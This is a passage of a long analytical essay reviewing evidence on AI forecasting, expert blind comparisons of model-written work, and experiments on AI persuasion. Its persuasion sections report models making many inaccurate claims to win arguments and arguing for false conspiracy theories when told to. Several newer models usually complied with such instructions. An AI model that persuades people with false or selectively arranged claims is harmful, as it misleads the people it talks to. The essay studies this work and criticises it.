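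Nobody can apply that correction to the sanctions memo, because there is no random sample of embargoes to check. The survey experiments also mostly measure how people answer questions after reading or seeing something, whereas an embargo works over years, as smugglers, generals and neighbouring governments all adapt to it. Language models were trained on far more of what ordinary Americans write about their opinions than of what officers in a closed dictatorship say to one another.

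### A forecast for 2040

Even the simplest kind of long-range forecast is hard to check. Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten how, in July, he tested FutureSearch's system on a project by Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system gave a probability of 7 per cent and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question.

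The agreement is useful evidence about the systems because it suggests that 7 per cent was not a fluke of one run, and that a customer can get in minutes roughly what a skilled person would have said. It is much weaker evidence about colds, because all three forecasters could have started from the same published facts and the same sensible habit of giving low odds to any plan that needs several difficult things to go right. If that habit is wrong for medical research over the next 14 years, all three forecasts will be wrong.

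Waiting until 2040 may not settle it either. FutureSearch notes that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population and that the pandemic distorted recent figures.

A forecaster's record on short-term questions could help us judge their long-term forecasts if the two were connected. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a connection in a tournament it held in 2022, where 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known. Participants who did well on these were about as worried about the year 2100 as those who did badly, with all correlations close to zero.

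The forecasters' short-range records give no reason to favour either side in the dispute over long-run risks, but this doesn't show that good short-range forecasters are bad at long-range forecasting. Because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, a weak connection could have gone unnoticed. The typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, much like Tetlock's experts two decades earlier.

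The institute has nonetheless begun to publish long-range forecasts by AI. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of various catastrophes, some as far ahead as 2100. The institute cites AI's results on ForecastBench as some reason to think that AI forecasting may now be the best available. In September, the models gave a 1.5 to 7.5 per cent chance, with a median of 6, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Human experts, asked a similar question, said 2 per cent. Success on questions that resolve within months can't show which of these estimates is most accurate.

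The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts. The models' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by about 42 per cent on the condition that AI became more capable over the next six months than they had forecast. A government could not use that figure to work out how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because a conditional forecast does not estimate the causal effect of a policy.

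A question about the distant future isn't always harder than one about next week. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. By contrast, someone who thoroughly understood both AI and economics might know almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Even if that is true, forecasters become good partly by finding out when they were wrong, which they can do every week with short-term questions but hardly ever with questions about 2050.

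### An unwelcome answer

Alexander also asked the two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1 per cent and Preseen's put it at 2.2 per cent. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that his own movement is putting a lot of money and effort into bringing about such a treaty. He rejected the forecasts because he thought the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and added that AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He admitted that this looked bad, since he complains in the same post that other people don't trust AI forecasters enough.

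His reason is weaker than it sounds, because the experts' better record is largely about what AI systems will be able to do, whereas a treaty depends on two governments. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. That is a reason to be unsure about the treaty, but it doesn't favour the people who hope for one over the systems that predict it is unlikely.

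Alexander could accept the number and still support the treaty. A 1 per cent chance can justify a lot of spending if success would matter enough, and the spending may raise the chance.

### The record on AI progress

He is right that forecasters have done badly on AI itself. The 2022 tournament included four questions about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of only 9.7 per cent, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many later misses, including his own. Several concern the Millennium problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

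| What happened | What forecasters had said |
|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance; domain experts: 8.6% |
| AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026 | Todd, in August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 |
| AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 for a problem of this kind (median) |
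| The same | Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 |
| The same | Top human and AI forecasters, in summer 2026: 5% chance during the year |

The last row, from Alexander, matters most here because it includes AI forecasters, who gave a 5 per cent chance to something that happened within months. One surprise proves little, but Alexander reports errors in the same direction every year.

These misses aren't independent, however, because most of them follow from a single misjudgement about the speed of progress. Todd explains that by early 2025 AI seemed to be improving faster than its long-run trend, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar compromise. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time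 at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at that time managed tasks of about five hours at that success rate, and by early March a new model managed about 12.

Some forecasters overestimated the pace of change. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also greatly overestimated how far the cost of green hydrogen would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. So readers can't correct such forecasts by assuming that technology always arrives earlier than predicted.

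In another survey, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted how the technology would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that they did well on most technical tests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were less accurate about how people would respond. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

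Errors about AI can also spread to forecasts on other subjects. In explaining its answer about colds, FutureSearch said that halving them by 2040 would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Its answer of 7 per cent therefore depends partly on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

### From theorems to politics

Some people also cite the mathematical results that forecasters failed to predict as a reason to trust AI. They argue that if a model can prove theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't prove for decades, it reasons better than any human expert, and people should give its views on politics the same weight as its mathematics.

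De Neufville makes a more careful version of this argument. He used to doubt AI forecasting partly because models seemed unable to produce new insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He writes that this objection no longer holds now that models solve important open problems in mathematics. He is right that the proofs remove one reason for thinking models must be bad at politics, but they don't show that models are good at it.

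Several of the abilities a model uses to write a proof should carry over to the study of human affairs. It has to break the problem into parts, try many approaches, notice when one has failed and keep track of a long argument. A model studying an embargo can use the same abilities to find past cases, read budget documents in several languages and follow up explanations that a busy analyst would skip. De Neufville says a model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

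Explanations of human affairs have no equivalent of the proof checker in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a simple program then confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A model can therefore succeed even if only one attempt in a thousand is correct, because the checker finds that one and rejects the rest. If a model writes a thousand explanations of why a government will fall, no such program can pick out the true one, and the best-written explanation may be false.

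The checker also helps in training. In politics, developers can reward forecasts that come true, but for explanations and recommendations they have to rely mostly on raters' opinions.

Long reasoning is also less dependable without a checker. Each step in a political argument is only probable, so the conclusion becomes less certain as more steps have to hold, whereas a valid proof is as certain with 200 steps as with two. If an analysis depends on 20 steps, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Good analysts deal with this by using several separate lines of evidence rather than a longer chain of reasoning, and models can do the same.

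People who doubt that AI's skills will transfer have been wrong before. AI went from solving hard problems with known answers to having new mathematical ideas much faster than Todd expected. Someone might reasonably expect a similarly quick move from mathematics to politics, but the earlier step didn't require models to manage without a check, because people can check new theorems as well as answers to old exercises.

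The forecasting contests are more direct evidence than the theorems. In the same months in which AI solved problems that no mathematician had solved, the best AI forecasting systems roughly tied with good human forecasters. The models' lead over people in mathematics has not so far carried over to predicting human affairs. Chance may leave little room for anyone to do better, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or the models may still lack something that forecasting requires.

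## What do experts find when they judge the models' written analysis?

Most analysis of human affairs is written as an essay, a brief or a report, like the sanctions memo, and can't be graded with a Brier score. Researchers usually rely instead on the judgment of people who do such work for a living. In a blind expert comparison, a professional reads two answers to the same task, one by a colleague and one by a model, and picks the better one without knowing which is which.

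### How a blind comparison works

OpenAI's test of this kind is *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and based them on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared a professional's answer with the models' answers. Each model tried each task three times and three graders judged every attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task. The average task would take a professional nearly seven hours.

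Graders could sometimes guess which answer came from a machine. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but did not edit the writing. They concede that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which the grader preferred its work or called a tie. Because ties count in full, a model can score above 50 per cent without winning more often than the professionals. If graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the model scores 60 per cent, and so would the professionals by the same measure. The percentage of comparisons the professionals won is a clearer measure.

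The original test dates from 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) give later scores.

| Results | Best model | Model won or tied | Professional won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| 2026 poster | Not named | About 74% | About 26% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

Other companies' models also did well in April, with 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if many of these results were ties, the models lost far less often than those in the 2025 paper.

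Newer models have mostly been compared with one another. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave an Elo rating for GDPval tasks instead of a score against professionals. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often graders will prefer one model's work to the other's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials for OpenAI's next major model left out GDPval altogether. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard that uses the GDPval tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 led in November with 1,866 points. The reference model has 1,600, so on the usual scale graders would prefer Claude's work about 82 per cent of the time. These ratings help customers choose between models, but they don't show how the models compare with people.

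### What kind of work the graders saw

GDPval's occupations include lawyers, financial analysts, journalists and compliance officers, but no historians, diplomats or intelligence analysts. Its tasks include drawing a stage plan for a touring band and writing a booking procedure for a private golf club in Hawaii. A high overall score is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can write a good memo on sanctions.

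The 2025 results also varied a lot with the format of the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 per cent of comparisons on tasks that called for slides and 46 per cent on those that called for a PDF, but only 14 per cent on those that called for plain text. GPT-5 won 22 per cent on plain text. Political analysis is mostly plain text, so the headline score may overstate how well the models do it. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides, so the format may not be the cause of the gap, and later models may have closed it.

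The tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out where to find things and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. An official who asks whether sanctions would bring down a government gives much less guidance than that, and working out what the question depends on is a large part of answering it.

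Business advice resembles the sanctions memo more than stage plans do. On OpenAI's internal test of management consulting tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 31.3 per cent. The published table shows improvement between models but includes no human consultants for comparison.

### Where experts preferred the human draft

Writing a literature review takes more judgement than writing most office documents, because the writer has to decide how a field's ideas fit together, which disputes matter and what is missing. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI research papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared pairs of anonymous draft reviews and gave separate verdicts on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness. They made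 about 3,000 judgements.

The human drafts ranked first on all five criteria. AI systems won only 208 (23 per cent) of the 904 matches against them that had a winner. GPT-5.2, the best AI system overall, was only 29 rating points behind people on support for claims, but 180 behind on structure and 249 behind on suggestions. The researchers found that the AI drafts often resembled efficient bibliographies.

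So models did worst on the parts of the task closest to insight. But the subject was AI research, where experts can at least agree on what many of the papers found. A review of the causes of a war could be easier or harder for a model. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since GPT-5.2.

Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the same comparisons to a model judge, a language model that rates the answers of language models. It reversed the experts' main finding:

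| Who wrote the draft | Experts' rating | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The researchers calculated the two sets of ratings separately, so numbers can't be compared across the two columns. The experts ranked people above all nine systems, but the model judge ranked them below seven of the nine. The judge put the AI systems in a fairly sensible order, so its most serious mistake was where it placed people. Anyone using it to find out whether AI had overtaken human reviewers would have got a clear answer that was wrong, at least by the experts' standards.

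When the researchers showed the judge examples of the experts' own decisions, the correlation between its ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79. This makes the judge better at predicting experts' preferences, including any that come from bad habits they share.

### An examination in Polish law

Law allows a stricter test because examiners can check an argument against the statutes. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an exam that includes writing a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam under the same time limits as the human candidates, but only the models could search a collection of statutes and past rulings.

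The official examiners marked the scripts against the usual criteria. The researchers also gave the scripts to GPT-4o, along with the criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Substance, examiners (of 90) | Substance, GPT-4o (of 90) | Style, examiners (of 10) | Style, GPT-4o (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

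The pass mark was 50 out of 100, but the examiners would have disqualified all three scripts for fundamental errors whatever their scores. The widest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, for which the examiners gave every script 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every script 28. The models had cited nonexistent articles and misapplied real ones. GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but its reasons for it were not.

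Three scripts on one case can't show how often models fail at law, and all three models are now old. The gap between GPT-4o's marks and the examiners' is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still awarded 77 marks for substance to a script that the examiners thought was worth 5. Developers who train models using judges like this one risk teaching them to produce well-written answers that apply the wrong law.

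GPT-4.1 also answered 74 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Karp and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil's bar examination, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but legal specialists found their written petitions incomplete or incoherent. Someone who tested only the models' knowledge of the law would have overestimated their ability to apply it.

### When experts disagree with each other

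The Polish examiners worked as a committee with an official marking scheme. Most comparisons rely on individual experts, who often disagree:

| What the experts compared | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|
| Literature reviews: overall usefulness | 86% |
| Literature reviews: coverage | 83% |
| GDPval answers | 71% |
| Literature reviews: structure | 64% |
| Literature reviews: support for claims | 56% |
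| Literature reviews: research suggestions | 56% |

The rates for GDPval and the literature reviews aren't strictly comparable, because the studies handled ties differently. Experts judging the literature reviews mostly agreed about which draft they would rather use, but they agreed much less about which one supported its claims better. Of the five questions, the one about support is the closest to asking which draft is true.

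Agreement between experts was also low in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared ten pairs of research reports written by an AI system, with five people judging each pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

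A simple model shows how weak a signal that is. Suppose one report in each pair is the one most experts would choose, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if they both pick it or both pick the other one:

Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree 58 per cent of the time, a single expert picks the more popular report only 70 per cent of the time (q = 0.7), because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A majority of five experts would pick it about 84 per cent of the time.

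Artiles and colleagues tested whether a model judge could stand in for the experts. It agreed with individual experts on 68 per cent of judgements, compared with 58 per cent agreement among the experts themselves, and it matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The researchers conclude that the judge tracks expert opinion, though the study contained little expert opinion to track. The comparison with 58 per cent slightly overstates the judge's performance, because under the simple model, always choosing the report most experts preferred would produce 70 per cent agreement with individual experts. But 68 per cent is close to that ceiling, so the judge did about as well as it could in this small sample.

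Low agreement could mean that the experts were bad judges or that the two reports were about equally good. Either way, a researcher can't learn much about quality from one expert's preference between such reports. Larger panels would help if the disagreement is random.

High agreement among experts doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In the study of literature reviews, two model judges from different companies agreed with each other on overall usefulness about 75 per cent of the time, although the main judge agreed with experts only 61 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues infer that the models share a taste for polished writing. Human experts trained in the same departments could also agree because they share tastes.

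### How much of the verdict is style?

Experts' preferences can depend heavily on prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, competed with three language models to write short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers then judged pairs of passages blind, as did 131 people without creative-writing training.

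When the models had only instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 per cent of the time. The lay judges preferred the AI passages both before and after fine-tuning, often because they were easier to follow. In interviews, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

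Style is a large part of what fiction judges are supposed to assess, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean they were fooled. It suggests that experts previously disliked AI prose because of habits that developers can train away. If developers also removed such habits from models' policy briefs, a model might start to win comparisons it used to lose, even if it understood politics no better.

GDPval offers some evidence from more ordinary work. The researchers wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its answers for mistakes, inspect the layout of its files and avoid wordiness. Its results against professionals improved by five percentage points. The prompt also eliminated black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Some of the improvement may have come from catching real errors, so we can't attribute all five points to better appearance.

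The 2025 rankings show the same pattern. The *GDPval* poster describes GPT-5 as stronger on accuracy, calculations and following instructions, and Claude as especially good on visual quality, yet Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher. Graders weren't necessarily wrong to care about appearance, since a client can't use an unreadable spreadsheet. But a reader who assumed the top-scoring model was the most accurate would have been wrong.

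Experts can judge more than the style of an analysis when they have something to check it against. The Polish examiners at first thought the models' judgments were legally valid, and GPT-4.1's looked almost like the work of a professional. They changed their minds once they examined the reasoning and the citations. An expert reading the sanctions memo could check the oil figure in the same way, but has no comparable source for checking a claim about what makes an army change sides.

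### What a win can establish

If experienced professionals repeatedly prefer a model's work to a human professional's, or can't choose between them, that is good evidence that the model's work would pass as professional in their field. By April 2026 the best models had met that standard on most of GDPval's tasks. That may be enough for an employer who has a well-defined task and someone to check the result.

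Experts' approval isn't evidence that the work is correct in ways they couldn't check. On average, GDPval's graders spent 109 minutes when they first assessed a task that would have taken nearly seven hours to do, so they couldn't have redone all of it. Some newer tests also check facts. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test, developed with the company Harvey, that compares each document with its sources and gives no credit to any document with a serious fabrication. This would catch an invented statute but not a false theory of why governments fall.

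When experts judge such theories, their approval can be no more reliable than their own judgement. The experts Tetlock studied forecast political events barely better than chance. If experts like these preferred a model's memo, that would mainly show that its argument was similar to one they would have made.

An average win rate also counts a disastrous answer the same as one that lost narrowly. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good. In 23 per cent of cases, the new graders thought the model's answer was better. But they called about 3 per cent of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis.

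A high win rate also doesn't show that a model is better than the best experts. Each comparison is with one answer from one professional, and the graders are professionals of the same kind. They may well recognise a memo that is better than they could have written, if its strengths are ones they already value. But a model that was right where the whole panel was wrong would probably lose marks, like the cancer detector in Manheim's example, and it could raise its score by agreeing with the panel.

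## Do models out-argue human experts, and does being right help them?

In persuasion experiments, researchers measure how far an argument shifts a listener's opinion, so they don't need a panel of graders. They can detect a model that argues better than any expert, even if no expert could say what makes its arguments better. But on most political questions, they can't tell whether the shift was towards the truth.

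*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting any data.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

In the first three experiments, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. To account for any change that comes from answering the same question twice, a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

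The persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement compared with that control group, in percentage points. If listeners average 58 after an argument and similar listeners average 50 after the neutral chat, the effect is 8 points. Many listeners may each have moved a little, so an 8-point effect needn't mean that 8 per cent changed sides.

The researchers gave most of the human persuaders good reasons to try hard:

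| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes and bonuses; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
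| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | The same, plus about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes; topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy statements they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

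The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, still led on all ten topics, and their lead was only slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue. The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

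In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, conversations with the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p, while conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They could fairly reply that giving away a few pence is a weak test of this.

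Other studies find large effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI led British adults to sign real petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that in this earlier work, conversations packed with information were less effective at producing political action.

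### Why the models win

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers think the number of factual claims explains most of the lead. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The restriction also lowered listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per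 cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between people and machines.

The analysis uses a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, so each doubling counts the same. Going from 12 claims to 37 is a little over one and a half doublings, and the unrestricted models were 4.2 points more persuasive, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 2.6 points. On this scale, a persuader who already makes many claims has to add more of them to get the same gain.

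The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The 89 per cent describes the averages of 13 groups and doesn't show how well claims predict any one listener's reaction. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't attribute its effect to the claims alone. The coached debaters also don't fit the explanation well. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose them better.

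Confident language is another possible explanation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) linked part of Claude's advantage over paid human persuaders to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". But the models in the experiments with debaters won even though they used fewer such words than the people did.

If persuasiveness depends on the number of claims, newer models may be more persuasive simply because they make more of them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports about 2.0 claims per message from a recent model, compared with 0.7 in a 2025 study that used the same instructions. The comparison was not controlled, but the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference.

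### Do listeners notice false claims?

The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 89 per cent for the number of all claims, true or false. With only 13 groups, that difference would be weak evidence on its own. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

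The researchers asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05).

Earlier work by several of the same researchers shows that making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 claims the models made, of which 81 per cent were accurate. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible, and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But under this instruction, only 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under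 other instructions. Some methods of training models to persuade also made them less accurate.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average in their experiments was under six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The combination would therefore produce six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

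The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models succeed. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Lying or being careless with facts therefore makes little difference to how persuasive a model is.

### Arguing for the right answer and the wrong one

Most policy disputes have no established right answer, so those experiments can't show whether it is easier to persuade people of the truth. Liu and colleagues used a quiz with known answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

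| Who tried to persuade the quiz takers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% |
| A person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Quiz takers followed Claude 89 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Being right helped Claude less than this gap suggests, because people who took the quiz alone already chose the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong.

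The quiz takers developed some resistance to Claude's persuasion. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. Liu and colleagues found that the lead shrank mainly because people became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers. Those who had stayed confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards.

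Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also used questions with known answers. In one experiment, human advisers changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33 per cent when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 did so 78 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. Being right clearly helped the human advisers, but GPT-5's smaller gap could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The experiment was too small to show that being right helps people more than it helps models. The human advisers did worst, at 26 per cent, when they had to argue for a wrong answer they had themselves rejected.

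Conspiracy theories are closer to politics than quiz questions are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions.

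Listeners also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and said they had heard less of the information before. The second finding is unsurprising, because invented evidence would be new to them.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the theories moved 16 per cent of listeners by at least 40 points, while arguments in favour moved only 7 per cent that far. After a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

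The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of the theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them hardly changed. The drop was partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining effect came largely from true facts, selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. The sanctions memo could mislead an official in the same way, even if the official checked the oil figure and the others beside it and found them all correct.

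Developers can influence how willing a model is to mislead. When Costello and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories even when told to promote them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also could not detect any lasting effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, by comparison, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

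It is unusual for one short conversation to measurably affect political opinion months later. But the AI's remaining lead over people was only 1.5 points, so a campaign would probably need many conversations with the same voters. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The contest may also have suited the models. Listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat, and everyone communicated in writing, whereas debaters usually speak. Persuaders and listeners were strangers, so the results may not apply to advice from a friend or family doctor. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers stopped people from pasting in prepared answers and stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. Both rules may have slowed the human persuaders down.

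### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

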